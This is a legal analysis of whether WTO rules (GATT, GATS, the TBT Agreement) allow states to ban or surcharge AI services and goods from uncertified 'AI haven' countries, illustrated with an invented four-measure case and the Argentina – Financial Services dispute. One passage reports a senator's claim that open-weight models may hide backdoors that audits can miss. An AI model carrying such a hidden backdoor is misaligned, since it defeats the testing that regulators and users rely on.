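# Trade-Law Limits on Penalizing AI Havens and the National Security Exception

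## What is an AI haven, and how might other states penalize one?

An AI haven is a state that hosts AI development or services that do not meet internationally agreed rules, whether or not that state signed them. The term follows "tax haven", and the worry is similar. If one country does not restrict a risky activity, firms can move there and keep selling to customers everywhere else. Other governments have little power over a company abroad, but they control access to their own markets, so the obvious penalties are commercial. They can bar the haven's AI services, refuse goods that contain its AI, or make either more expensive.

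Trade law restricts such penalties. Most states belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose members promise one another access to their markets on non-discriminatory terms. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) covers goods, and the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) covers services. A member that shuts out another member's products because of their origin usually has to justify doing so. Both treaties contain exceptions for aims such as health and public morals, and for essential security interests. No WTO ruling has yet settled whether any of these exceptions would cover a penalty on an AI haven.

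### Three legal positions

Much depends on which treaties the haven has joined.

A haven that belongs to the WTO but never joined the AI agreement is the hardest kind to penalize lawfully. A treaty binds only the states that consent to it, so this haven has not breached the AI agreement, and it keeps all its rights under the GATT and the GATS. It is probably also the most likely kind of haven, since a government that hopes to attract unregulated developers has little reason to sign.

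A state that joined the AI agreement and then broke it has a weaker case against being penalized, because it accepted the rules and perhaps also the penalty, if the agreement provides for one. But a WTO panel (the body of first instance in a trade dispute) hears claims under the WTO's own agreements, and consent given in a separate treaty does not automatically cancel a state's rights under them.

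A state outside the WTO, such as North Korea, has no WTO rights to lose and cannot bring a case. But AI software can be built into other products. If a factory in a WTO member uses that state's software in its machines, a ban on those machines affects the member, which can complain.

### Certifying countries instead of firms

The main proposal for penalties of this kind is in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023). It calls for an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would set minimum standards for civilian AI and certify jurisdictions rather than firms or AI projects. A jurisdiction could fail certification because its regulations are too lax or because it does not enforce them (Trager, Kreps and Harack, *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*). *International Governance of Civilian AI* sketches one possible set of standards.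 A certified country would require a licence to develop and deploy frontier models (general-purpose models capable enough to endanger public safety) trained with more than, for example, 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations. It would also license firms that do large-scale training, and data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips.

Participating states would penalize countries that lack a certificate through their own domestic laws, which would prohibit imports of goods whose supply chains embody AI from uncertified jurisdictions. These states could also stop exporting chips and other AI inputs there. Civil aviation already works somewhat like this. The US Federal Aviation Administration assesses whether other countries meet international safety standards, and it can prohibit a failing country's airlines from operating in the United States.

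The proposal's wording leaves the scope of the import ban unclear. Trager and colleagues mostly refer to goods that "embody" or "integrate" uncertified AI, but their summary of the regime extends the import standard to any AI involved in developing a product. The narrower wording would ban a robot that runs on the haven's software but not a wooden chair. The wider wording would also ban the chair if its designer drew it with the haven's model. That version would be far harder to enforce, and harder to defend because the chair contains nothing dangerous.

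Certifying countries rather than individual firms also means that a careful firm in an uncertified country loses its market along with careless ones. The proposal takes this approach so that domestic regulators would inspect the leading AI companies, and international inspectors would not pick up the companies' technical secrets and spread them. Trager and colleagues mention the alternative of making trade conditional on direct monitoring of firms by the IAIO or a leading state. They expect that to be controversial as an extraterritorial use of law, and they think it might make certification less attractive.

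The plan's most distinctive feature is that it can make enforcement a condition of certification. Normally, a state that bans trade with a treaty-breaker faces more expensive imports and an angry trading partner, while every other state shares the benefit, so each has a motive to wait for another to act. Under the stronger form of the proposal, a state must write the import and export restrictions into its own law before it can obtain a certificate. A government that kept trading freely with the haven would then risk losing its own certificate and, with it, access to the other certified markets. Enforcement becomes the default, and states that want to avoid it must organise to change the rules.

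Trager and colleagues concede that this version needs more political will at the start. It is also brittle, because if a few large markets left, others might follow until the regime ended or shrank to its weaker form, in which states are only asked to enforce. A state that must impose a ban to stay certified also gives up its freedom to choose a milder measure, and it may later have to explain to a trade panel why no milder measure would have been enough.

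The case for using trade rests partly on a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, which found that treaties with enforcement provisions tied to trade and finance are the most likely to achieve their aims. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) draws on the same finding and compares the certification plan with the EU's AI Act, which keeps non-compliant AI systems out of the EU market. The comparison holds only in part, because the EU rule depends on whether the system complies, wherever it was made, whereas the certification plan depends on the country. Trade law treats these two kinds of rule very differently, and the proposal includes a legal appendix on the subject.

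The IAIO would not need a treaty to give it special powers, because its leverage would come from national import laws. An uncertified country may therefore never have made any international commitments about AI, which matters for its legal position.

### Trade measures in the treaty drafts

Later drafts rely more on withholding exports than on refusing imports. The most complete is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans. The agreement is much stricter than the certification plan. Its opening terms would ban training above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the level at which Trager and colleagues suggest requiring a licence.

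The draft has two sorts of trade measure against states that stay out. Article VI sets a presumption of denial for any sale of AI chips, or of the equipment for making them, to non-party states, whatever they are doing. The commentary adds that parties could go further and bar outsiders from renting chips remotely or using AI models over the internet. Article XII allows parties to take "Protective Actions", up to sabotage and military strikes, when there is credible evidence that a state or other actor, party or not, is developing superintelligence or imminently intends to. Except in urgent cases, they should first try other means, the first listed being trade restrictions or economic sanctions.

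None of this amounts to a standing import ban. The closest provision in MIRI's *Summary* (2026), which covers all fifteen articles, is Article XII's general reference to trade restrictions. Signatories must "assist, or not impede" reasonable measures against non-signatories, but they need not take any themselves, which is nearly the opposite of the stronger certification plan. The draft is tougher on a state that withdraws. Under Article XV, that state must give twelve months' notice and give up or disable its large chip clusters, and it remains exposed to Protective Actions afterwards.

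*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) also proposes controlling the supply of computing power, through export controls, production caps and licensing schemes. The preference for export controls makes sense if the aim is to stop dangerous training before it starts, because an import ban only makes the result of that training harder to sell.

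No binding global agreement with penalties of this kind exists, so the AI haven is for now hypothetical, defined by rules that states have yet to agree on. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, imposes legal obligations on the states that ratify it, as the Berlin think tank GPPi notes, but it has no trade penalties for outsiders. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026), in the conference version of their draft, still write that the political will for their agreement is lacking. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), by a largely Chinese group of contributors, calls for a framework centred on the United Nations and criticises export controls and "technological blockades" as zero-sum thinking.

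### A present-day restriction by origin

Restrictions based on a model's country of origin are a more immediate prospect. On November 20, 2026, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairs of two US House committees, released a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The report's twelve recommendations include barring China-developed models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions of critical infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

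This is a recommendation, not a law, and China is not an AI haven as defined above, because the complaint against it does not rest on any agreed international standard. Much government purchasing falls outside the WTO's ordinary non-discrimination duties, so the federal-contract part is probably easier to defend than a ban on commercial sales. The infrastructure part more closely resembles a haven penalty because it could reach private operators.

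The chairs' foreword, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), explains the recommendation by comparing AI models to network equipment from the Chinese firms Huawei and ZTE, which Congress eventually funded a $5 billion programme to remove. The chairs argue that AI models are worse because a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without having to disclose where it came from. Any customs authority that had to keep out goods containing the haven's AI would face the same problem.

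The report also finds that Chinese models' behaviour and security properties can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. Senator Tom Cotton made a similar point in a letter to the Commerce Secretary, covered in Semafor's *Republican urges Trump administration to ban Chinese AI for contractors*, saying that open-weight models may hide backdoors and that audits give only limited assurance. These limits on testing are the best argument for judging models by origin. A government with reliable tests could test every model and ignore where it came from, but the less reliable the tests are, the more the government has to depend on what it knows about the developer and its regulator.

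### An invented case with four measures

Suppose that several countries have agreed on AI oversight standards and that an international body certifies the countries that meet them. One WTO member, the host state, has not joined the agreement and has no certificate. A firm there has trained a frontier model without the licence the standards require. The firm sells access to the model over the internet and supplies the control software for warehouse robots that a factory in the host state builds and exports.

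The market state is a WTO member with a certificate. Its businesses subscribe to the model and buy the robots. They could also buy from AI firms at home or in other certified countries. Nobody has yet traced any harm to the host state's model, but the market state's government is worried about the model and wants to press the host state to adopt the standards. It considers four measures.

| Measure | What the market state would do | What triggers it | Main WTO agreement |
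|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ban AI services from uncertified countries | The supplier's country | GATS |
| B | Ban goods that embody AI from uncertified countries | The country behind the AI inside the product | GATT |
| C | Put a surcharge on AI services from uncertified countries | The supplier's country | GATS |
| D | Ban any model that fails a safety test, wherever it comes from | The model's own test result | GATS for online access, GATT for robots |

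Measure B is the narrower form of the certification plan's import ban. Measure A extends the ban to services, which matter more when customers can reach a model through a web browser. Measure C leaves the market open but charges for access. Measure D drops the certificate. It would let the host state's firm keep selling if its model passed the test, and it would shut out a domestic model that failed. It would also put much less pressure on the host state's government, because a firm could pass the test while its home country still regulated no one.

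### How a WTO case runs

Only governments can bring a WTO complaint, so the AI firm would first have to persuade the host state to take up its cause. The host state then requests consultations with the market state. If these fail to settle the matter within 60 days, it can ask for a panel, normally of three people. The market state can delay the panel's creation by one meeting but cannot veto it. The panel hears both sides and issues a report, which becomes binding on adoption by the WTO's members unless one of the parties appeals. (The Appellate Body, the WTO's court of appeal, has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019.)

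Panels ordinarily ask first whether the measure breaches an obligation and, only if it does, whether an exception excuses it. The complainant must prove the breach, and the respondent must prove that the exception applies. This follows from *US – Wool Shirts and Blouses* (1997), in which the Appellate Body held that whichever side asserts a claim or a defence has to prove it.

The host state therefore bears the burden at the breach stage. It must make a prima facie case, which means identifying the measure, naming the obligation, and offering enough evidence and argument that the panel would have to rule against the market state if that state gave no effective answer. The factual part should be fairly easy against Measures A to C, because the discrimination is in the text, which lets suppliers from certified countries sell freely but not suppliers from the host state. Measure D mentions no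 country, so the host state would need evidence about how the test operates and who fails it to show that it works against its firm in practice.

Once the host state has proved a breach, the market state must prove that an exception covers its measure. Many of the general exceptions require it to show that the measure is "necessary" for a permitted aim. In *US – Gambling* (2005), a dispute over online betting, the Appellate Body held that a defending state need not rule out every alternative in advance. If the complaining state names a less restrictive alternative, the defender must then show why it is not reasonably available or would not achieve the defender's aim. The host state would surely name Measure D as the alternative to Measure A. The security exception raises a prior dispute over whether the market state must prove anything to a panel, since some governments maintain that a state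 invoking the exception is the sole judge of its own security.

The second stage is also difficult for the market state in practice, because it has to justify its fears about a model trained in a country that admits no outside inspectors, and the firm and the host government hold most of the evidence. A panel may request information from either party, and if the host state refuses, the panel may draw adverse inferences. But it is not obliged to, and a market state that acts before any harm has occurred would be unwise to rest its defence on such inferences.

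## Which trade obligations would a ban or penalty break?

Negotiators settled the texts of the GATS and the modern GATT by 1994, and neither treaty mentions AI. The market state could therefore begin its defence of Measure A by arguing that it never promised anything about AI.

### Do rules from 1994 cover AI?

In *Artificial Intelligence and Trade*, Chander (2021) rejects two forms of the argument that trade agreements do not cover AI. One is that if AI appears neither in the agreements nor in a member's schedule of commitments (the service sectors it promised to open), applying them to AI would bind governments to something they never expected. Chander replies that the GATS covers any measure "affecting trade in services", whatever technology delivers the service.

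The case law mostly supports this reply. In *China – Audiovisual Products* (2009), China argued that its promise to open the distribution of sound recordings covered only physical copies. The Appellate Body held that the promise also covered music sent over the internet, whether or not such distribution had been feasible when China joined the WTO, because the words were generic enough for their application to change over time. In *US – Gambling*, the United States likewise lost its argument that its promise to open "other recreational services" did not include betting.

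Music sent over the internet is recognisably the same product as music on a disc, but it is less clear that a model which writes software, drafts contracts and answers medical questions is the same product as the "data processing" of the early 1990s. Soprana (2022), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, finds some uncertainty here because AI ties computer programs to cognitive abilities in a way older software did not. A 2015 WTO working paper by R. Zhang, which Chander cites, records the more extreme view that a commitment cannot cover any unforeseen service, even one that fits the sector's definition. That view is hard to reconcile with *China – Audiovisual Products*, and even if it were right, it would only shrink the list of sectors the market state had promised to open. Most-favoured-nation treatment, an important duty under the GATS, applies to services in every sector, whether or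 not the state promised to open it.

The second argument is that AI is a method, and trade law covers what a firm supplies, not how the firm supplies it. Chander answers that regulators of services routinely look at methods and providers, because customers can seldom inspect a service before buying it. That is why accountants and engineers need licences. The argument would not help the market state much anyway, because if AI is only a method, the host-state firm supplies ordinary services by that method and Measure A restricts ordinary trade.

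### Goods, services and the four modes of supply

The warehouse robots fall under the GATT, and online access to the model falls under the GATS. The GATS divides trade in services into four "modes" according to where the supplier and customer are. The WTO's *The General Agreement on Trade in Services* (2022) gives examples of each. In mode 1, cross-border supply, the supplier and customer stay in their own countries, as when a patient gets medical advice from abroad by telephone. In mode 2, the customer goes abroad, as tourists and students do. In mode 3, the supplier sets up a branch or subsidiary in the customer's country, and in mode 4, a person goes abroad to do the work.

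When a business in the market state sends a question to a computer in the host state and gets an answer back, it is receiving a service through mode 1. The *US – Gambling* panel held that a mode 1 commitment covers every means of delivery, including the internet, unless the schedule provides otherwise.

The firm could change the mode of supply by opening a subsidiary in the market state and running the model in a data centre there. The host state would then have to rely on the market state's mode 3 commitments, which may be narrower or wider. If the firm instead rented servers in a certified country, it would still be a host-state supplier, and the GATS protects a member's suppliers as well as services from its territory.

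The model is harder to classify if the firm sells copies for customers to download and run on their own machines. Software on a disc is a good, but governments have never agreed whether the same software sent electronically is a good or a service. Jose (2026), in *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy*, notes that the WTO's 1998 work programme on electronic commerce left the question unresolved and that it remains open. The answer would matter a great deal to the host state, because the GATT prohibits import bans on all goods, whereas the GATS duties that apply most directly to a ban depend on what the market state promised.

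One measure can also fall under both the GATT and the GATS, as the Appellate Body held in *EC – Bananas III* (1997). If the robots keep using the host-state firm's servers after delivery, Measure B stops both a shipment of goods and a cross-border (mode 1) service.

### Which sector a general-purpose model belongs to

To rely on a commitment, the host state must show that its firm's service belongs to a sector in the market state's schedule. Most schedules follow a WTO list of 12 sectors and about 160 subsectors, and many add codes from a 1991 United Nations catalogue, the provisional Central Product Classification (CPC). A service is supposed to fit only one category. The three main candidates for AI are data processing (CPC 843), another computer service such as databases (CPC 844), or the sector in which the customer uses the AI, such as health (CPC 931). Soprana lists classification among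 the factors that determine how tightly the GATS constrains AI policy.

Chander gives the example of a phone app that judges whether a skin lesion is cancerous. Under the CPC's rules, a service is classified by the more specific description or, if that gives no answer, by the component that gives the service its essential character. "Medical diagnosis" is more specific than "data processing", so a state that had opened data processing but not health services could probably keep the app out without breaking a market access commitment. In *China – Electronic Payment Services* (2012), the panel doubted that one could identify the more specific description so easily, but it reached much the same result by treating a bundle of services as one "integrated service" with its own category.

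The host-state firm sells something less specialised than a skin app. Its best argument is that it supplies data processing and its subscribers decide what to do with the output. When a subscribing hospital in the market state diagnoses a patient, the hospital supplies the health service and the firm supplies an input. The market state could reply that the same model is a health service when sold directly to patients as a medical adviser. Both could be right, because they are describing different sales. Measure A would still be a breach, because it bans AI services in every sector, and banning them in one committed sector is enough.

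A related dispute is whether a commitment to open a service also covers its inputs. Chander argues that a state that has opened medical diagnosis to foreign providers cannot require them to use domestic AI, since such conditions could leave the commitment with little effect. This is in some tension with the WTO's 2001 scheduling guidelines, under which the supplier of a committed service gains no right to supply uncommitted services that are inputs to it. Chander reads the guidelines as restricting such inputs only when a firm sells them for some other purpose.

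### Most-favoured-nation treatment for services

Article II of the GATS requires a member to treat services and suppliers from every other member no less favourably than like services and suppliers from any other country. Measure A lets AI firms from certified countries sell but shuts out the host state's firm. Measure C charges that firm more than it charges firms from certified countries. Both measures breach Article II if the services are "like", which roughly means that they compete closely enough. The market state would surely argue that a certificate makes the services unlike.

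A member has three ways around the duty, none of them promising. The first is to list an exemption, but a member could do that only when the GATS took effect or when it joined the WTO, so an existing member could not list one for AI now. Exemptions should in principle last no more than ten years, though more than 90 members still maintain some, mostly for transport and audiovisual services.

Article V lets members give better treatment to partners in an economic integration agreement. The agreement must have "substantial sectoral coverage" and remove substantially all discrimination between its parties, so one about AI oversight alone would not qualify.

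Article VII allows a member to recognise licences, certificates or requirements met in some countries and not in others, despite the most-favoured-nation rule. The market state could present its reliance on certificates as recognition of this kind. According to the WTO introduction, however, other members must have the chance to negotiate their way into a recognition agreement or, where a state grants recognition on its own, to show that their requirements deserve it too. Recognition must also not become a means of discriminating between trading partners. A certification scheme open to every government would help meet these conditions. But besides sparing certified suppliers a second inspection, Measure A leaves the host state's firm no way to prove its own compliance.

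### What the EU promised on computer services

Market access (Article XVI) and national treatment (Article XVII) depend on each member's schedule of commitments. The EU's 1994 schedule shows how much access a large market may have committed to before AI was a consideration. It lists data processing (CPC 843) beside software implementation and database services. For modes 1, 2 and 3, the entry under both market access and national treatment is "None", which means no limitations and therefore full access. "Unbound" would mean no commitment. The EU is not unusual, since Chander and a co-author counted at least 77 countries with commitments on data processing, though some of these may cover only part of the category.

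If the market state has a schedule like the EU's, it may not impose any of the six kinds of limit listed in Article XVI, which include caps on the number of suppliers, the value of transactions and the quantity of output. Measure A would breach the article because WTO adjudicators treat a total ban as a quota of zero. Measure C would not, because a surcharge is not one of the six limits.

Article XVII prohibits treating foreign services and suppliers less favourably than like domestic ones. Measure A breaches this rule too, because the market state has a certificate and its own AI firms can go on selling. Measure C also breaches it, because the surcharge falls on the host-state firm and not on its domestic competitors. By imposing a surcharge instead of a ban, the market state therefore avoids one of the three claims it would face over a ban.

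Measure D is easier to defend, since the host state would have to prove discrimination in practice. The host state might also argue under Article XVI that a model which fails the test faces a quota of zero. The market state would answer that a standard any supplier can meet is not a quota. Such standards fall under Article VI, on domestic regulation. In committed sectors, paragraph 5 of that article bars a member from undermining its commitments through technical standards that lack objective and transparent criteria or are more burdensome than necessary to ensure quality. The paragraph applies only if trading partners could not reasonably have expected the standard when the member made its commitment. That helps the host state a little, as nobody in 1994 could have foreseen a test for frontier models. The market state can answer that everyone should have expected governments to regulate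 new dangers as they appeared.

A government may withdraw a commitment, but Article XXI requires it to negotiate compensation with the members affected. The United States began this process in 2007, after losing the gambling case. Withdrawal would be a poor bargain for the market state because it would end its duties on data processing under Articles XVI and XVII but not its most-favoured-nation duty.

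### The duties on goods

The host state has an easier case against Measure B because the GATT's non-discrimination duties and its rule against import bans do not depend on a list of promised sectors. Article XI prohibits import bans and quotas but allows restrictions through duties, taxes and other charges. In the closest precedent, *US – Shrimp* (1998), the United States had banned shrimp from countries it had not certified as protecting sea turtles. The panel found a breach of Article XI, and the United States did not appeal that finding but relied on an exception.

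Article I, the most-favoured-nation rule for goods, covers import duties and formalities as well as rules on domestic sale. Measure B breaches it if robots from certified countries can enter while like robots from the host state cannot. A third country whose factories use the host state's software could bring the same claim.

The market state could improve its position, though not under Article I of the GATT, by redrafting Measure B, which stops only imports. If the law also stopped domestic factories from putting the host state's AI into their robots, the ban would look more like an ordinary rule on what may be sold. A note to Article III treats such a rule as internal regulation even when customs officers enforce it at the border. The market state would then owe national treatment under Article III, which requires it to treat imported robots no less favourably than like domestic ones. It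 could argue that the ban keeps every robot with the forbidden software off the market, wherever it was built. The host state would reply that domestic factories mostly use domestic AI, so the burden falls on imports.

The note to Article III would also do less for the wider ban, which would cover even a wooden chair if its designer used the host state's model. In two disputes over tuna in the early 1990s, GATT panels read the note as covering only rules that apply to the product itself. Members never adopted those reports, so the reports carry little authority. But if a later panel followed them, it would judge the ban on the chair under Article XI, as an import ban.

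### When the technical barriers rules apply

The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT Agreement) adds duties for goods but not services. It governs "technical regulations", which are mandatory rules that set product characteristics or related production methods. Two Appellate Body rulings support different conclusions about whether Measure B is a technical regulation. In *EC – Asbestos* (2001), the Appellate Body held that a French ban on products containing asbestos was a technical regulation because being asbestos-free is a product characteristic. In *EC – Seal Products* (2014), it held that an EU ban on seal products, with exceptions based on who had hunted the seal and why, did not set product characteristics.

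The TBT Agreement probably does not govern Measure B as drafted. The measure bars robots that contain certain software, but that software need not differ in any way from software that the market state allows. It is barred because of the country that oversees its developer, which is closer to the identity of the hunter in the seal rules than to the presence of asbestos in a product. The host state could still argue that the Agreement applies because training a model without a licence is a production method. The Appellate Body did not decide whether the seal rules laid down production methods.

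Measure D is a clearer case. A safety test that robots must pass sets product characteristics, so the TBT Agreement applies to the test for robots. The test must not discriminate, and it must not restrict trade more than necessary to achieve a legitimate objective. Under the agreement, these objectives include human safety and national security requirements.

A regulation that pursues one of the named objectives and follows a relevant international standard is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade. In *US – Tuna II* (2012), the Appellate Body held that a standard counts as international only if the body that approves it is open to all WTO members on a non-discriminatory basis. The market state might base its test on the standards behind the AI certificates, but the presumption would not apply if those standards came from a club that admits states by invitation.

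### Government purchasing

If the market state only stopped its own ministries from buying the host state's AI, most of these claims would disappear. Article XIII of the GATS exempts government procurement from Articles II, XVI and XVII if the government buys the service for its own purposes and not for commercial resale. The GATT similarly exempts government procurement from national treatment. A separate Agreement on Government Procurement restricts discrimination, but only between the members that have joined it and only for the purchases they have listed.

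These carve-outs would only partly help the House chairs' proposal on federal contract work. A rule about what software a contractor may use to fulfil a government contract fits within them fairly well, but a rule that the contractor must drop the software from all its business, including work for private clients, also affects purchases that the government is not making.

### The surcharge after the e-commerce moratorium

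From 1998, WTO members repeatedly promised not to impose customs duties on electronic transmissions. This promise, the e-commerce moratorium, expired in March 2026, when ministers meeting in Yaoundé, Cameroon, could not agree on how long to extend it. Jose reports that Brazil and Türkiye wanted two years and the United States wanted nearly five. According to the US Trade Representative's *Press Release Regarding the WTO’s 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026), Brazil and Türkiye blocked an extension to the end of 2030 that 164 members had accepted.

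Türkiye has since said it will not block a temporary extension. But the WTO's General Council, which can act between ministerial meetings, took no decision on the lapsed moratorium in October 2026, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*. The next ministerial conference is not due until 2028. The WTO's *Director-General urges members to turn engagement into results ahead of next Ministerial* (2026) reports that, as of November 30, substantive negotiations had not resumed in any area.

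For Measure C, the lapse removes a political obstacle more than a legal one. Ministers never adopted the moratorium under the GATT or the GATS, so no member could bring a WTO case for breach of the moratorium alone. Governments also disagreed about what it covered. India, South Africa and Indonesia read it as protecting only the transmission itself, the "bits and bytes", which left states free to put a duty on the content. An intermediate reading, found mainly in academic work, also covered digital versions of things once sold physically, such as films and software. The EU, Japan and others read it as protecting everything sent over the internet. Only this broadest reading would clearly have covered a subscription to an AI model.

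The GATS duties still apply after the moratorium expires. A surcharge on the host state's firm but not on firms from certified countries breaches Article II, and also Article XVII where the market state has promised national treatment.

In practice, the market state would probably collect the surcharge as a tax on subscriptions, because a customs duty on answers from a chatbot is hard to administer. Officials would have to decide when the import takes place, what it is worth and where it comes from. Indonesia is the only WTO member known to have created a tariff heading for software sent electronically, and it set the rate at zero. (The origin problem may become more tractable: the African Continental Free Trade Area's digital trade protocol already ties duty-free treatment to rules of origin for digital products.)

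Jose suggests that duties collected in this way might count as internal taxation and fall outside WTO rules. That may be true of a tax that everyone pays, but the argument is not persuasive for a discriminatory one. The GATS covers measures of any form that affect trade in services, and one of its general exceptions excuses certain differences in direct taxation, which would be pointless if the agreement did not cover taxes.

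Meanwhile, 23 members have renewed the promise among themselves, announcing that they would impose no customs duties on one another's electronic transmissions from May 8, 2026. A larger group of 67 has concluded an Agreement on Electronic Commerce, and Article 11 permanently bars the parties from imposing such duties on either the transmission or its content. The participants include China and the EU but not the United States, as Kanth (2026) reports in *MC14*.

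The Agreement on Electronic Commerce is not yet in force. It needs 45 acceptances (WTO, *Declaration on Interim Arrangements for the Agreement on Electronic Commerce*, 2026), and participants are aiming for mid-2027 (MLex, *WTO members target mid-2027 entry into force of e-commerce agreement*, 2026). Switzerland is consulting on the text until January 28, 2027 (Ziegler, 2026, in *WTO*).

The e-commerce agreement's place in the WTO is also in dispute. The participants want to add it to the WTO's own rules, which requires a consensus they have not obtained. In July 2026 the United States told the General Council that it is not a WTO agreement, and India and Pakistan questioned the use of WTO staff and institutions to run it (Trade β Blog, 2026, *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal*). In October the United States objected to the Director-General acting as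 depositary, the official who receives the acceptances, and the EU defended her (Trade β Blog, *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’*, 2026).

In the invented case, the agreement's effect depends on which states have joined, because Article 3 provides that the agreement creates no rights or obligations for WTO members that have not accepted it. If the host state stays out, it cannot use Article 11 against the surcharge. If both states join and the agreement takes effect, a surcharge in the form of a customs duty would break the agreement, giving the market state another reason to use a tax.

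### The four measures against each duty

The table applies if the market state made the same commitments on data processing as the EU and the products in question are "like" those they compete with. It does not cover the exceptions.

| Duty | A: ban on AI services | B: ban on goods embodying AI | C: surcharge on AI services | D: ban on models that fail a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most-favoured-nation treatment, services (GATS II) | Breach | Breach if the robots rely on a remote service | Breach | Breach only if the test disadvantages host-state suppliers in practice |
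| Market access (GATS XVI) | Breach | Possible breach if the robots rely on a remote service | No breach | Disputed: quota or quality standard |
| National treatment, services (GATS XVII) | Breach | Possible breach if the robots rely on a remote service | Breach | Breach only if the test favours domestic suppliers in practice |
| Most-favoured-nation treatment, goods (GATT I) | Applies only if downloads count as goods | Breach | Applies only if downloads count as goods | For robots, breach only if the test disadvantages host-state products in practice |
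| National treatment, goods (GATT III) | Applies only if downloads count as goods | Applies if the ban also covers domestic robots; breach if imports bear the burden | Applies only if downloads count as goods | For robots, breach only if the test favours domestic products in practice |
| Rule against import bans (GATT XI) | Applies only if downloads count as goods | Breach if the ban covers imports only | No breach | Probably no breach if domestic robots face the same test |
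| TBT Agreement | Does not apply to services | Probably does not apply | Does not apply to services | Applies to robots; the test must be no stricter than necessary |

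## May a state treat suppliers from non-compliant countries differently?

Most of the discrimination claims against the market state depend on AI services from the host state being "like" those from certified countries. If they are not, the most-favoured-nation and national treatment duties do not apply to the comparison, and Measure C, the surcharge, would be lawful without needing an exception. The market access claim against Measure A and the import-ban claim against Measure B would remain, because neither claim depends on likeness.

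The closest WTO case is *Argentina – Financial Services*, in which Panama challenged penalties on countries that Argentina listed as uncooperative on tax.

### Argentina's list and its eight rules

Argentina had great difficulty taxing money its residents kept abroad. *National Tax Regulation, Voluntary International Standards, and the GATS* (Delimatsis and Hoekman, 2018) cites an estimate that Argentines held about $210 billion offshore in 2015 and had declared about $30 billion to the tax authorities.

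An Argentine decree of May 2013 divided countries into "cooperative" and "non-cooperative". A country counted as cooperative if it had signed an agreement to exchange tax information with Argentina and actually exchanged it, or if it had opened negotiations for such an agreement. The tax authority kept the list of cooperative countries and updated it every year. The WTO Appellate Body's report in *Argentina* (2016) describes eight rules that disadvantaged suppliers from non-cooperative countries or the Argentines who dealt with them.

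| Subject | What Argentina did if the country was non-cooperative |
|---|---|
| Interest paid to foreign lenders | Taxed the whole payment at 35%, instead of 43% of it |
| Money entering Argentina | Presumed that it was unexplained wealth unless the taxpayer proved otherwise |
| Prices in cross-border deals | Valued the deal as if the two parties were related companies |
| Business expenses | Allowed the deduction only in the year of payment |
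| Reinsurance | Banned it at first, then allowed it on extra conditions from March 2014 |
| Orders on the capital market | Required the client to be an intermediary whose home supervisor had signed an information-sharing memorandum |
| Branches in Buenos Aires | Required proof that the company did significant business abroad |
| Taking investments out of Argentina | Required the central bank's permission |

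The tax on interest resembles Measure C because it left the market open but raised the cost of using it from about 15% of the payment to 35%. The original reinsurance ban resembles Measure A.

Panama claimed that all eight rules broke the most-favoured-nation duty. Argentina replied that it was following the recommendations of the Global Forum, which sets standards for exchanging tax information, and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering. It defended six of the rules under GATS Article XIV(c), which excuses measures necessary to secure compliance with a state's own laws. It defended the rules on reinsurance and capital markets under a separate exception for prudential financial regulation.

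### The problem with Panama's promotion

In January 2014, while the case was under way, Argentina moved Panama to the cooperative list. Panama had not agreed to share any tax information and was not negotiating to do so.

This damaged Argentina's case at both stages. On likeness, the panel was willing to consider whether access to tax information made some suppliers different from others. But the cooperative list now included both countries that shared information and countries that did not, so the panel said it could not make the comparison. It concluded that the services were like "by reason of origin", and in September 2015 it found that all eight rules broke the most-favoured-nation duty.

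The WTO panel accepted that the six rules Argentina defended under Article XIV(c) were designed to enforce Argentine law and necessary to do so. They failed only under the chapeau, the opening paragraph of the exception, which forbids arbitrary discrimination. Argentina said it was penalizing countries that withheld tax information, but it did not penalize one country that withheld it. The panel also rejected Argentina's prudential defence of the other two rules.

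The panel rejected a national treatment claim against three of the tax rules. Argentina could obtain tax information on its own suppliers, so the panel saw these rules as removing an advantage that suppliers in secretive countries had over domestic ones.

Oddly, Panama won by pointing out that Argentina had treated it too well. The October 2015 commentary *WTO Panel Report on Argentine “Sanctions” Against Panama Tax Haven* notes that the countries actually harmed were those still off the list, such as Hong Kong. On this approach, any WTO member could challenge a country list by finding one undeserving country on it.

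A market state that wants to penalize AI havens is therefore vulnerable to challenge if it makes diplomatic exceptions. If it exempts an ally whose AI regulator exists only on paper, the host state could argue that oversight is not the market state's real aim. An international body would be less tempted than Argentina's tax authority to make such exceptions, but it could repeat Argentina's mistake by giving provisional certificates to governments that had only begun talks.

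### Why the Appellate Body reversed the panel

Both sides appealed, and in April 2016 the Appellate Body reversed the findings of likeness. No breach was left standing, so Argentina won.

The Appellate Body accepted that a panel may presume that services and suppliers are like if a measure distinguishes between them exclusively by origin, so the complainant doesn't have to prove likeness in such cases. The respondent can rebut the presumption by showing that origin is not the only basis for the distinction, or that some other factor affects how the services compete. If the rebuttal succeeds, the panel must determine likeness by comparing the services before it can find a breach. The Appellate Body thought the presumption would be available less often for services than for goods, partly because the GATS requires a comparison of suppliers as well as services.

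The panel had neither met the conditions for the shortcut nor made the full comparison. It had found that the difference in treatment was "due to origin", but not exclusively, and had said that a country's regulatory framework determined whether it was on the list. Argentina had also submitted evidence that access to tax information affected competition, but the panel had stopped analyzing that evidence without reaching a conclusion.

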